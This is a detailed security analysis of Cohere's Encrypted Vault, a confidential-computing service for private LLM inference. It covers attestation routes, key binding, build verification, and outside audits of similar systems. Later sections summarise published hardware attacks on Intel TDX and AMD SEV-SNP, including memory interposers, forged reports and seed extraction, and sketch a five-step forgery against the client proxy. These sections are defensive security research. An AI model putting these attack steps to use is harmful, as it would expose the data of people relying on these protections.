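Intel depends on Nvidia to check GPU evidence, whether it uses Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) or a local program. If NRAS is unavailable, Intel returns an error and issues no token. The local program still gets its reference values and certificate information from Nvidia.

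The routes also differ in what the bank can show an auditor. On the Intel route, anyone with Intel's public key can check Intel's signature. Cohere's *Compliance*, which describes both routes, says that on the AMD route the proxy signs the token with a temporary key that exists only inside the proxy, so a third party can't verify the token afterwards. The bank could show a regulator its own record of the check, but the regulator would have to trust the bank and its proxy. In August, Cohere said that each token gave customers "a verifiable record", without mentioning this exception.

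### Checking Intel's verifier

Intel offers a method called Faithful Verification for checking its verification service, Intel Trust Authority. The small programs that make up the service run in enclaves protected by SGX, an Intel technology older than TDX. When each program starts, Intel stores its attestation evidence in a database. Every token lists the programs that helped produce it.

Intel's *Faithful Verification tool* (2024) explains how a customer uses these records. The customer submits a token, and the tool downloads a report on the programs listed in the token. The tool then checks the programs' SGX evidence without using Intel Trust Authority's verification services, and compares their measurements with a list of permitted versions.

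This would help if a rogue employee had replaced part of the service with a program that approved everything. It offers much less protection against Intel, because the tool gets certificates and security requirements from another Intel service and the enclaves run on Intel processors. Intel keeps the records for only two years, so a bank that must keep evidence for longer would need to download the reports before then, which the tool allows.

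The security company CENSUS tested attestation on early-access Google Cloud machines with Intel TDX and Nvidia H100s, using both Intel Trust Authority and NRAS. It found that the core steps "performed as expected". This is some evidence that the general method works on Intel machines, but CENSUS didn't test Cohere's proxy or the AMD machines in Azure.

### Why an impostor can't swap the key

Genuine evidence alone would not protect the loan file. An attacker who controlled the load balancer could pass on the vault's evidence but replace the vault's OHTTP public key with their own. If the proxy accepted both, it would encrypt the file with the attacker's key, and the attacker could decrypt it.

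Cohere prevents this by binding the public key to the evidence. The hardware report has a small data field that software in the VM can fill before the chip signs the report. According to Cohere, this field carries the vault's public key. In Intel's format, the field contains a hash of the nonce and other supplied data, and the sample token includes a public key in that data.

The attacker now has a few options, and none gives them the file:

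- If they replace the key, it no longer matches the signed evidence.
- If they change the evidence to include their key, the signature fails.
- If they pass on both unchanged, the proxy encrypts the file for the real vault, and they can't decrypt it.
- If they run their own software in a genuine TEE, they can get a signed report containing their own key, but the software measurements won't match the policy.

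Cohere's two descriptions of the AMD data field are slightly inconsistent. Cohere says in one that the field carries the OHTTP key, and in the other that it ties the report to the virtual TPM's keys. Most likely, the AMD report identifies the virtual TPM on Azure, and the virtual TPM then signs data that includes the OHTTP key. This would still stop the attacker, but the binding would depend on the paravisor as well as the AMD chip.

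None of the fields Cohere lists in the evidence gives the machine's location, so a bank with rules about where its data may go still has to take Cohere's word that the vault is in the United States. Birkholz and colleagues note that a verifier can trust every device from a manufacturer or only particular devices. They say the narrower choice is often important because someone who physically has a device can attack it in more ways, and may even obtain the keys to forge a report.

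### Once at startup, or on every request?

Kerner wrote in September that it was "not entirely clear" whether verification happens once when the environment starts or on every request. Cohere's November documentation describes something between the two.

The vault measures its software at startup. The proxy checks the evidence before each session and, according to Cohere, again whenever the encryption key changes. On the AMD route, the proxy sends a new nonce each time it fetches the key. On the Intel route, the vault regularly gets a new token.

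If the loan officer asks 40 questions in a morning, the first should trigger a full check. The proxy can encrypt the rest with the key it has already checked. It runs another full check if the vault changes its key or the proxy starts a new session. Cohere doesn't say how long a session lasts or how often the key changes, so the bank can't work out the longest possible gap between checks.

Reusing a verified key is reasonable, because only a machine with the private key can decrypt the requests. But replicas share their OHTTP keys, so the loan file may go to a replica that the bank's proxy never checked.

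A recent check can also rely on old measurements. The nonce proves that the vault signed its evidence after receiving the proxy's challenge, but Birkholz and colleagues note that the values inside may be much older. A vault that started on Monday can correctly report Monday's measurements on Friday. If an attacker had used a bug on Wednesday to change the inference program in memory, the startup registers would still hold the same values. Cohere's statement that the result reflects the vault's "current state" is therefore too strong, because the result wouldn't reveal this kind of attack.

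Cohere also returns an attestation certificate with each response, according to its general overview and to Govindassamy, who told Kerner that the report comes with "every inference". But Cohere's developer instructions mention the certificate only for the Python package, conseel, where it appears in a response header. They don't say whether an application using the container also receives it.

The certificate arrives after the vault has processed the prompt, so it can help the bank investigate a problem but can't prevent the bank from sending a file to the wrong machine. In August, Cohere said the client checks the certificate, but in November it said the customer's application "can check" it. A bank that wants this extra check should probably write the code for it.

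On the AMD route, the certificate that comes with each response may be only the proxy's record of its latest check, rather than new hardware evidence about that request. Cohere says that the proxy creates the AMD token itself, and the response header has "attestation-token" in its name, which suggests that it may carry the same token.

### Warnings the bank could miss

Cohere's web application shows a green shield beside each model in an Encrypted Vault. Clicking it opens the attestation details, which look much like the evidence the proxy checks. But Cohere warns that the display is only informational, because nothing connects it to the machine that handles the bank's requests. Cohere also controls the web application, so relying on the shield would still mean trusting Cohere.

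Intel marks a machine as OutOfDate when its firmware lacks the latest security updates. Cohere treats this as a warning rather than a failure, and recommends reviewing it for sensitive workloads. The bank could therefore keep sending loan files to an otherwise valid Intel vault with known security flaws, without anyone at the bank having seen the warning.

For example, the service issued Intel's sample token in June 2026 for a machine whose security level dated from May 2025. The token lists six security advisories and has the status OutOfDate, but its signature is still valid.

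If the proxy rejected every outdated machine, a new Intel update could cut customers off until the cloud provider installed it. But Intel allows policies to check whether a machine is up to date, so Cohere could set a stricter rule for customers who would accept the interruptions. Cohere's AMD policy already sets a minimum firmware version.

### Approved code can still be harmful

A valid report shows which code is running but doesn't show that the code is harmless. If Cohere released software that logged prompts, and Cohere added that software's measurements to the approved policy, the hardware would still sign an accurate report and the proxy would still send the loan file.

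Nvidia advises that systems with strict security needs may still require a source review, an outside audit or evidence from reproducible builds.

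## What source code and independent audits can show

To learn what the approved software does with a loan file, someone has to read the source code its programmers wrote, because the compiled version in the vault is much harder to follow. A few lines among many thousands could copy each decrypted prompt into an error report and send it out of the vault. The bank therefore needs someone it trusts to read the code, and a way to confirm that the vault runs that same code.

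### What Cohere has published

Cohere's documentation describes much of the serving stack as already open, although Kerner reported in September that Cohere planned to open the full stack. In August, Cohere listed the build pipeline, the container policy and the container images inside the confidential VM as open source. Those containers presumably include the inference server, the program that loads the model and answers prompts. If so, Cohere had listed the server as open source before Kerner's report. In November, Cohere described the vault image, the container policy and the workload as "open and reproducibly built".

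Other public evidence covers only part of the system. In July 2026, the page of Cohere on GitHub, a website for sharing code, included its own copies of three open-source projects:

- guest-components, a set of tools that run inside a confidential VM and include its attestation software
- cloud-api-adaptor, which starts such VMs through a cloud provider
- TNG, the gateway that Cohere's client proxy is probably built on

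The server half of TNG decrypts each request and forwards it to the application, so it would handle readable prompts if Cohere uses it in the vault. The inference server did not appear on the page, but the page showed only 10 of Cohere's 62 code repositories.

Cohere says it publishes its attestation policies in a public repository called Integritee. Web searches up to early December 2026 did not find the repository's page or licence, though it most likely exists, because the proxy has to download policies from it. The searches also found no published audit of the Encrypted Vault, and Cohere's pages on security, attestation and compliance don't name an outside auditor.

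Anyone can download both forms of the client proxy, and Cohere describes the source code as "open for inspection". That is a weaker promise than open source, which would also give auditors a licence to modify the code and share the result. The original TNG from Inclavare Containers has the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows both but doesn't require Cohere to publish its own changes.

Some of the vault's supporting code is public. Until Cohere publishes the inference server's source under a clear licence, the bank should treat the open-source release of the full serving stack as planned, not complete.

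### From source code to the bank's proxy

An auditor who has the source still has to connect it to the running vault. In Cohere's design, the connection has several links:

1. Cohere keeps the source in a repository. Each saved version, called a commit, has its own hash, so an auditor can state exactly which version they read.
2. A build system compiles that version into the vault's disk image. If the build is reproducible, anyone who repeats it gets identical files.
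3. Those files determine the measurements that the vault will report.
4. Cohere lists the expected measurements in an attestation policy and publishes it as a release in Integritee.
5. Integritee's release workflow, an automated script, signs the release with Sigstore, a signing system for software. Rekor, Sigstore's public log, records the signature.
6. On the AMD route, the bank's proxy downloads the release, and installs it only if the signature is valid.

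The bank can also check the result by hand. The proxy reports the hashes of the CPU and GPU policies it applied. According to Cohere, these should match the hashes of two policy files in the release, and the signed file predicate.json lists the same hashes. On the Intel route, Cohere registers the policy with Intel and publishes it in the same releases. Cohere describes the automatic signature check only for AMD vaults, so a bank with an Intel vault may have to do its own check of the release.

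Traditional signing relies on a private key that a company keeps for years, and an attacker who steals it can sign anything. GitHub's *Introducing Artifact Attestations* (2024) explains how Sigstore reduces this risk. A workflow creates a new key pair and gets a certificate that identifies it and lasts ten minutes. The workflow signs the file and throws the private key away. A separate service countersigns the time, which proves the workflow made the signature within those ten minutes.

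A valid signature shows that Integritee's workflow produced the release, but the release could still be harmful. The same point, "Signed != secure" (signed does not equal secure), appears in slides from a talk about GitHub's system at the open-source conference FOSDEM.

Cohere calls GitHub "an availability dependency rather than a trust dependency", meaning that a GitHub outage could stop the proxy from getting a policy, but GitHub couldn't substitute a false one. This is true of the download, but GitHub may also have a role in signing. If the release workflow runs on GitHub's own service, as is usual for a GitHub repository, GitHub confirms the workflow's identity when the workflow requests the certificate. Someone who took over that service, or Cohere's GitHub account, might get a valid signature on a false policy.

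Rekor makes such a signature hard to hide. Much like dm-verity, it reduces its entries to a single root hash, which it computes by combining hashes in pairs. Proving that a particular release is included takes three hashes in a log of eight entries and about 30 in a log of a billion. If Rekor's operator altered an old entry, the root would change, and anyone who had kept the earlier root could detect the alteration.

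### Can outsiders rebuild the vault?

The second link, from source to disk image, is the hardest to verify, and attackers have exploited it before. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) describes how attackers broke into the build server of the software company SolarWinds in 2020 and added code to its updates. The source in the repository never changed, so reading it would not have revealed the attack. In the XZ Utils attack of 2024, the malicious file was in the package sent out to be built but not in the repository.

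A reproducible build lets an outsider catch such changes by compiling the source on another machine and comparing the results. But two untampered builds can differ because of many irrelevant details, including timestamps, the order of files on a disk, and the name of the build folder. The Linux distribution Debian needed twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image. About 2% of the packages in its 2023 release still could not be reproduced exactly.

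One of Cohere's own builds had a similar problem in May 2026. *ci* (alhassankhedr-cohere, 2026), a proposed change to Cohere's code, sets out a new way to build a confidential VM image from source. The older method patched a ready-made image with whatever program files were on the host machine and left no record of where they came from. The new method would lock the source code to specific versions and publish a signed record of the build.

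But according to the same proposal, each kernel build creates a new random key and signs Nvidia's driver modules with it, and the kernel accepts only modules with a matching signature. Two people who build the same source therefore get different signatures and different disk images. The dm-verity root hash would differ too, so even a rebuild from unmodified source would not match Cohere's measurements.

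The developer called the build reproducible because it used fixed versions of the source. In its November documentation, Cohere goes further, saying that outsiders can rebuild the files and confirm the measurements. Cohere may have solved the problem by then. The proposal, which had not yet been accepted, was for Intel machines with Nvidia B200 GPUs. It also mentions a separate set of images built with another tool. The Azure vaults may use those images.

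Automated review tools also left warnings on the proposal:

- The build downloaded two programs without checking their integrity.
- Its records gave the name of a code branch, which can change, instead of the exact commit.
- Anyone able to push code to a temporary branch could have replaced the image tagged "cohere-latest".

The developer had already asked colleagues to remove the temporary branch setting before accepting the change. The warnings don't show that Cohere ever shipped a compromised image, but an auditor would need to examine the build system as well as the code that goes into it.

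### Building inside a TEE

Hugenroth and colleagues, at the universities of Cambridge and Linz, propose attestable builds for software that is hard to reproduce. Instead of repeating the build, the customer checks evidence that it ran correctly the first time:

1. A TEE starts from an open-source machine image.
2. It downloads the source and records a hash of it before the build begins.
3. It compiles the source inside a sandbox, a restricted area within the VM.
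4. The hardware signs a statement covering the machine image, the source hash and the finished file.
5. A public log records the statement, and the customer checks it against the file they received.

The hardware measures the VM only at startup, so without the sandbox, malicious build instructions could tamper with the software that records the hashes.

The prototype used Amazon's Nitro enclaves and compiled large projects, including the Linux kernel and the Clang compiler. It added 42 seconds of start-up time and made builds take about 14% longer, or up to 68% longer with a more strictly isolated sandbox. An automated reviewer estimated that Cohere's image build takes about three hours. At the same rates, the prototype would add about 26 minutes to that build, or a little over two hours with the stricter sandbox.

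An attestable build could work even with Cohere's random signing keys, because nobody has to produce the same file twice. It also works for closed-source software, so Cohere could show its source privately to one auditor and still let customers confirm that the vault's image came from that source. Lunal, which makes confidential-computing tools, has published a tool for such builds called Kettle, according to the company's GitHub page.

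The disadvantage is that customers have to trust another TEE. With a reproducible build, a customer who distrusts Intel can repeat the build on a different machine. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by running a reproducible build in TEEs from several manufacturers. If the results match, the customer is safe as long as at least one manufacturer is trustworthy, and doesn't have to decide which. But this still requires a build that gives identical results.

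### A release that logs prompts

An approved release that sent every prompt to an outside server would pass attestation, whether the cause was a dishonest employee or a careless change to the error reports. The table shows what each check would find on an AMD vault.

| Check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's and Nvidia's signatures | Pass | The hardware is genuine and reports the new software accurately |
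| Measurements against the policy | Pass | Cohere added the new measurements to the policy |
| Sigstore signature on the policy | Pass | Integritee's real workflow signed it |
| Rekor entry | Present | Rekor records releases without judging them |
| Link between the OHTTP key and the vault | Pass | The key does belong to the vault |
| Rebuild from the published source | Depends | The files match if the source includes the logging code, and differ if Cohere left it out |
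| Source review | May find the logging code | Someone has to read the code and recognise what it does |

In its August FAQ, Cohere says that an "unexpected or tampered build" fails verification. This would stop a cloud administrator who swapped the image, but a build that Cohere itself approved would pass.

An outside reviewer who compared the new source with the previous version would have the best chance of noticing the change. Someone watching Rekor would see a new release but could not tell from the hashes alone what had changed. The bank could not see the vault's outgoing connections. The cloud provider might notice a new connection but would have no obvious reason to find it suspicious.

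Rekor would therefore expose the release without preventing the harm, since the bank could send hundreds of loan files before anyone read the new code. But the log would keep Cohere from denying afterwards that it had published the policy, and the prospect of being caught may discourage a deliberate attack.

A public log also makes it harder to attack one customer in secret. Meta has a similar aim for Private Processing, the system that runs AI features on WhatsApp messages. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) calls this aim "non-targetability", meaning that an attacker should not be able to target one user without attempting to compromise the whole system.

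Cohere's design may not prevent an attack on a single customer, such as a bank. Each Integritee release lists the measurements of every approved workload, and each customer has a separate vault. Cohere could add a harmful workload to the public list and load it only in the bank's vault. Every customer's proxy would accept the policy, but only the bank's data would be exposed. An auditor would therefore have to match every listed measurement to reviewed source code, including measurements for workloads that seem unused.

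The bank could prevent the harm by accepting only policies that its reviewer had approved. Cohere's instructions explain how to pin the proxy to one version, but not how to keep it on an older policy release. A bank that pinned the proxy might still accept new vault software automatically. If the bank did hold back new policies, the proxy would refuse to connect after each vault update until the reviewer finished.

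### The software on the bank's side

A harmful version of the client proxy could undo all these checks by skipping attestation or copying the loan file before encrypting it, and the vault's evidence would not reveal either.

Cohere recommends using a specific version of the container, such as 0.6.0. This keeps out unreviewed updates only if the version number keeps referring to the same file, and whoever controls the registry may be able to attach it to a different one. The bank would be safer specifying the container's hash, which changes if the file does, but it would then have to watch for security fixes and install them itself.

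The value of a fixed version also depends on how good the first review was. The bank could build the proxy from source instead of downloading it, if Cohere's published code is complete. Reading the Python package, conseel, may not be enough. Cohere lists the processors and operating systems the package supports, which suggests that it contains compiled code, and TNG is written in Rust, a compiled language.

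Cohere's ordinary Python library needs the same scrutiny, because in Cohere's example it receives the prompt before conseel encrypts it. On PyPI, the main download site for Python packages, the library's page (*cohere 7.3.2*) shows no record of how Cohere built the files. PyPI describes itself as a place for distributing packages, "not a service for auditing them".

A firewall could limit the damage from a harmful proxy by letting it reach only the vault and the services it needs for verification. But the proxy could still hide data in the readable headers of its requests to the vault, and Cohere runs the load balancer that reads those headers.

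### Firmware that stays closed

Even a perfect audit of Cohere's code would not cover the closed-source firmware and virtual devices that hardware makers and cloud platforms supply. Attestation can confirm that these are genuine and identify the version running, but customers can't inspect how they work.

Cohere says how much trust this requires varies by platform. The bank can refuse versions with known flaws, but it has to rely on the manufacturers and their own reviewers to find those flaws.

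### What auditors found in similar services

WhatsApp's Private Processing is the closest comparison to an Encrypted Vault on Azure. It uses AMD confidential VMs, Nvidia GPUs in confidential-computing mode and OHTTP, and is meant to stop even Meta from reading the messages. Meta commissioned two outside reviews before releasing it.

The security company Trail of Bits spent 12 weeks of work auditing Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp. Its report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 issues, of which 8 were high severity, 4 medium, 4 low and 12 informational. The high-severity issues could have let attackers bypass the system's privacy guarantees, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). CyberInsider's *WhatsApp private inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws* (2026) reported that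 Meta addressed all 28 issues before release.

One of the high-severity findings was that remote attestation lacked "freshness guarantees", which protect against replayed evidence. Cohere's AMD route is meant to get this protection from its nonce, but only a code review could show whether Cohere's proxy generates and checks its nonces correctly. A low-severity finding was that the client could log sensitive data.

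The consulting firm NCC Group carried out the other review, which took 115 person-days according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks*. The consultants mainly read source code. They examined the inference software, the GPU settings, and the logs and metrics inside the confidential VMs, among other things (NCC Group, 2025). They also retested Meta's fixes. heise online's *Writing Help* reports 21 findings, which brings the total for the two reviews to 49, though some may overlap.

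NCC Group judged the system's privacy protections to be strong, but warned about its dependence on outside parties. One of these, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), is the internet company Cloudflare, which keeps the public log of the TEE images and of hashes of the instructions given to the model. The log is therefore outside the provider's control, as Rekor is for Cohere.

In a smaller review from 26 May to 13 June 2025, two consultants from zkSecurity examined dstack, an open-source framework from Phala Network for running containers in Intel confidential VMs. They reviewed the attestation libraries, the software that answers attestation requests inside the VM, and the files that define the VM's operating-system image.

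zkSecurity found a program called qemu-guest-agent in the production image. It normally lets the host machine send commands to a virtual machine, which is risky in a system meant to keep the host out. zkSecurity also found that the firmware build trusted the host program that manages the VMs. Phala Network addressed the findings in version 0.5.3, and zkSecurity recommended further audits of the parts it hadn't covered.

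dstack also comes with a tool that calculates the expected measurements on an ordinary computer. A similar tool for the Encrypted Vault would help the bank's auditor get from a rebuilt image to the values that the proxy should accept.

NCC Group's *Reports* also lists an outside review of Google's Private AI Compute service among its 2025 publications. Apple's Private Cloud Compute inspired an open-source framework called OpenPCC. OpenPCC's project page calls the framework "fully open, auditable" and says that companies can run it on their own machines. Outsiders could therefore study a design similar to Apple's, but a review of OpenPCC's code would not establish what Apple's servers run.

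The WhatsApp reviews give reason to expect that a first audit of Cohere's vault would find serious problems. Meta had a large engineering team and a detailed list of threats, and its system still had eight high-severity flaws before launch. Cohere's vault may have fewer, since it doesn't try to hide who is sending a request, but without a published audit customers can't tell whether it does.

An audit would also have to identify the software it covered in a way the bank could check. Hugenroth and colleagues note that audit reports usually give a source commit, not the hash of the finished product. An audit of the Encrypted Vault would be more useful if it also gave the Integritee release, so the bank could match the report to the policy its proxy applies. After Cohere updated the vault, the bank would need someone to review the changes before relying on that audit again.

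## Laboratory attacks on the protected hardware

Even well-audited software depends on the chips to keep the machine's operator out. Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly bypassed those protections in the laboratory, on the same families of Intel and AMD technology that Encrypted Vaults use. Some attacks require opening the server and inserting a device. Others need only software, but it must have the kind of control over the machine that a cloud provider's software has.

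Web searches up to early December 2026 found no published attack on Cohere's service. Any conclusion about a vault is therefore inferred from experiments on other systems.

### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that steals secrets by watching the traffic between a processor and its memory. The Hacker News (2025) reported that it works on DDR5, the type of memory in current servers.

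The attacker places an interposer, a small piece of hardware, between a memory module and its slot on the motherboard. The security writer Bruce Schneier noted that the attacker must also control the operating system's kernel (Schneier 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*). This requirement would stop most intruders but not the machine's operator, who already controls the kernel.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues put the cost of the equipment, most of it second-hand, at under $1,000. Earlier work had estimated around $170,000 for such a setup. Companies that relied on TEEs had often argued that physical attacks needed an expensive laboratory.

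The researchers tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon processors and AMD's Zen 5 processors. The results differed:

- **Intel:** They extracted a key that vouches for the processor's attestation reports. With it, they could sign a report stating that any software they liked was running in a genuine SGX or TDX environment. The machine they took the key from had Intel's best security status, UpToDate.
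- **AMD:** They extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while it ran inside a confidential VM. AMD's newest chips have a feature called Ciphertext Hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading a VM's encrypted memory. It made no difference, because the interposer reads the wires directly.

### Why the memory encryption leaks

Server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. TEE.fail exploits this without breaking the encryption key.

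Suppose a program at the bank uses one memory address to record whether each loan is approved. At that address, "yes" always encrypts to 7F and "no" to C2. An observer who sees 7F, C2, C2, 7F can tell the first and fourth loans had the same outcome. If the observer knows the first was approved, they can read all four without the key.

A whole loan file is much harder to recover this way, because long passages of text rarely repeat exactly. Private keys are more exposed, because programs often calculate with them by looking up values in a small table, and the digits of the key determine which values are looked up. Chuang and colleagues built a dictionary of the table's ciphertexts, recognised each lookup as it happened, and recovered Intel's key from a single signature.

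Intel's older SGX for PCs varied the encryption with every write, which prevents this. But it supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory, while the server version supports up to a terabyte. Intel has told the researchers that no microcode update (a change to the processor's low-level instructions) can fix the encryption in existing chips.

### Passing Nvidia's check without protection

The researchers then used their stolen Intel key against dstack, the framework that zkSecurity had reviewed. They signed a false report for the CPU and presented a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as their own, so they didn't have to break the GPU.

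Two applications built on dstack accepted this combination. One hosted programming notebooks and the other was an interface to a language model. Both passed Nvidia's attestation while their workloads ran without TEE protection, so the operator could have read everything.

Nvidia's check correctly confirmed that a real, properly configured GPU existed somewhere, but nothing reliable tied that GPU to the machine doing the work. This is the closest published experiment to an attack on an Encrypted Vault, which also combines a CPU report with an Nvidia report. However, the experiment tested dstack, and Cohere's proxy may check the connection between the two reports more carefully.

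### WireTap, Battering RAM and DDRop

Researchers had made two attacks on older DDR4 memory public only weeks before TEE.fail. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, was TEE.fail's direct predecessor. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, WireTap extracted an SGX attestation key. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, worked on both Intel and AMD servers.

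WireTap's device is passive and only records encrypted traffic. Battering RAM's is active and redirects the processor's requests to the wrong place in memory, so an attacker can read and change data there. DDR5's new command format makes that redirection impractical, so current servers faced only passive attacks until September 2026.

That month, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, presented an active attack on DDR5.

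| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail | DDRop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 | DDR5 |
| What the device does | Records traffic | Redirects memory requests | Records traffic | Discards writes |
| Cost of equipment | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | $159 in parts |
| Main result | Stole an SGX attestation key | Read and changed SGX-protected memory | Stole an Intel attestation key and signing keys from an AMD VM | Read a TDX VM's memory and forged a TDX measurement |

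DDRop exploits a different gap in the encryption. The processor can decrypt the data it reads from memory but can't tell whether that data is the latest version. If a program changes a balance from 500 to 20 and the device discards that write, the processor later reads the old value of 500, which still decrypts normally.

The researchers used this to switch another customer's TDX VM into debug mode, with a 50% chance of success per attempt. The host could then copy the VM's memory as plaintext and restore the original settings. The VM's attestation status stayed the same throughout, so a client proxy that checked whether debugging was off would not have detected the change.

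They also started their own backdoored VM and overwrote its launch measurement with a trusted VM's. Intel's hardware then signed a report containing the false value. This would probably let them fake the later measurements too, since the first firmware to run starts the chain of measurements. Malicious firmware could add the hashes of approved software to the registers and load something else.

Intel recommends a stronger memory setting, cryptographic integrity, against attacks like Battering RAM. That setting would have stopped the debug-mode attack but not the forged measurement. The effect on AMD's SEV-SNP was more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

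### The chipmakers' reply

AMD responded to TEE.fail the day it was published, saying in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position and lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and the newer Xeon 6 as affected.

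Intel had also declined to assign WireTap or Battering RAM a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. It pointed to a 2021 publication that described the limits of its memory encryption. Both companies responded similarly to DDRop a year later.

Chuang and colleagues accept that the chipmakers excluded these attacks. But they object that many services use TEEs so that customers don't have to trust the operator, who often has the easiest access to the hardware. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that DDRop needs only one brief visit, and the attacker can do the rest through software.

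The chipmakers have a fair point, since they published the exclusion years in advance. But the exclusion fits poorly with how companies sell the technology. Govindassamy said the cloud provider can't see customer data, and made no exception for a provider that physically tampers with the hardware.

Cohere's August documentation lists "deep physical access" as a remaining risk. Its examples are power analysis, electromagnetic analysis and chip probing, which all sound considerably harder than fitting an interposer, a small board, under a memory module. Cohere says on the same page that the design defends against a privileged insider at the cloud provider. An insider with an interposer seems to be both a remaining risk and a threat the design is supposed to stop. Cohere should say plainly that the design doesn't protect against such an insider.

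### Attacks that need only software

Chipmakers can't dismiss software attacks in the same way, because confidential VMs are designed to protect against a malicious host. Most of the recent software attacks target AMD.

Several attacks exploit the internal network that carries data around an AMD chip. Software on the host can change some of the network's routes before the protections are fully in place. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) used this to read and change a confidential VM's memory and forge its attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reported that the attack worked every time. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) made AMD's security processor write values of their choice to memory. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes another such attack, which leaves important memory protections switched off while the startup checks still pass.

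Earlier, *RMPocalypse* (2025) attacked the table that records which VM owns each part of memory. StackWarp, from the German research centre CISPA, instead interferes with a processor feature that helps programs keep track of their place. In *StackWarp*, Theobald (2026) writes that the attack affects AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors.

Intel's TDX has had serious flaws too. Google and Intel reviewed it together in 2025, concentrating on almost 35,000 lines of code added for features such as moving a running VM from one machine to another. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports one vulnerability that gave the host full control of a protected VM and four that leaked memory from TDX's own software. Google found no evidence that anyone had used them against its customers.

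The table also draws on The Hacker News (2026) for StackWarp's patches, and on The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* for Mior and a related attack, Skyfall. BadFuse, the attack in the fifth row, needs a longer explanation.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse (2025) | Control of the hypervisor | Defeats SEV-SNP's protections on Zen 3, 4 and 5 | AMD has issued updates |
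| StackWarp (January 2026) | Control of the host, and a program sharing a core with the VM | Runs code in the VM and can steal private keys | Microcode from July and October 2025 |
| TDX review (February 2026) | Control of the hypervisor | Full control of a VM | Updated TDX software |
| Fabricked (April 2026) | Control of the host's software | Reads and changes VM memory; forges reports | AMD has issued updates |
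| BadFuse (May 2026) | Control of the host and its stored firmware, on AMD's Milan chips | Forges reports for any firmware version | None; AMD sees no need for action |
| Skyfall (November 2026) | Control of the hypervisor | Reads VM data | Microcode dated August; firmware for server makers planned for November |
| Mior (November 2026) | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS | Reads and changes VM memory; forges reports | SEV firmware dated August; firmware for server makers planned for December |

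These fixes help the bank only if its proxy refuses machines that lack them. On the AMD route, Cohere has to raise the policy's minimum firmware version after each update. A policy can also reject machines where programs share processor cores, which should block StackWarp. An Intel vault could still have the flaws Google found, because an OutOfDate status is only a warning.

### BadFuse and the key that survives updates

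Requiring a minimum firmware version works only if a machine can't report a false version. AMD tries to guarantee this by giving each version a different signing key.

Every chip contains a secret seed. Suppose there are three firmware versions. The chip hashes the seed once to make the secret for version 3, twice for version 2, and three times for version 1. Version 3 can compute the older secrets by hashing its own secret again, but version 1 can't reverse the hash to get the newer ones. Someone who breaks into version 1 therefore can't sign a report as version 3. Real chips allow 256 versions of each component.

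Anyone who gets the original seed can calculate all the secrets. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, obtained the seed on EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP, without having to open the machine. They loaded old firmware with a known flaw, took over the security processor, and then extracted the seed through a second flaw in the hardware that stores it.

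AMD replied that no action was necessary, because the attack begins with a vulnerability it had already disclosed. This isn't convincing, because the versioned keys exist to stop old vulnerabilities from affecting reports about new firmware, and BadFuse shows that on Milan they don't. The flawed startup code is also permanently built into the chip. The simplest protection for a customer is to reject all reports from Milan processors.

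### Who could reach the bank's vault?

Cohere ran its October beta in Azure, so an attacker who wanted to put an interposer in the bank's vault would have to get at a server in a Microsoft data centre. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest three ways this could happen with cloud servers in general:

- A technician, administrator or contractor with access to the racks could install the device.
- Someone could tamper with the hardware before it reached the data centre.
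- A government could compel the provider to give it access.

Cohere's employees probably couldn't enter an Azure server room. Even a Microsoft technician would need to control the host's software and know which server was running the vault. If Microsoft gives these jobs to different people, the technician would need an accomplice.

The vault's private OHTTP key would be an obvious target for a successful intruder, because it can decrypt recorded requests to every replica that shares it. The vault computes with this key whenever it decrypts a request, much as OpenSSL did with the keys that the TEE.fail attack extracted from an AMD machine. But nobody has demonstrated such a theft on a vault, and Cohere's encryption software may handle its keys differently from the version of OpenSSL in that experiment.

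None of the four devices would directly read the H100's memory, which is sealed inside the GPU's package. This gives prompts only limited protection, because they all pass through CPU memory first.

### Could a forged report deceive the proxy?

An attacker might not need to go anywhere near the bank's vault. They could try to convince the proxy that a completely different machine was the vault. On the Intel route, the attack would look like this:

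1. The attacker steals an attestation key from an Intel server that they own.
2. They create an OHTTP key pair and sign a false report. It contains their public key and the measurements from Cohere's published policy.
3. They add a genuine Nvidia report from another computer.
4. Intel Trust Authority accepts the evidence and issues a token.
5. The attacker intercepts the bank's connection and presents the token. The proxy encrypts the loan file with the attacker's key.

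TEE.fail demonstrated the key theft, the false TDX reports and the borrowed Nvidia report. The last two steps are inferences. Intel's service would probably accept the report, because the stolen key comes with a valid Intel certificate and an UpToDate status. But it should reject the report if Intel has learned of the theft and revoked the certificate. The proxy might also have a check that Cohere hasn't described.

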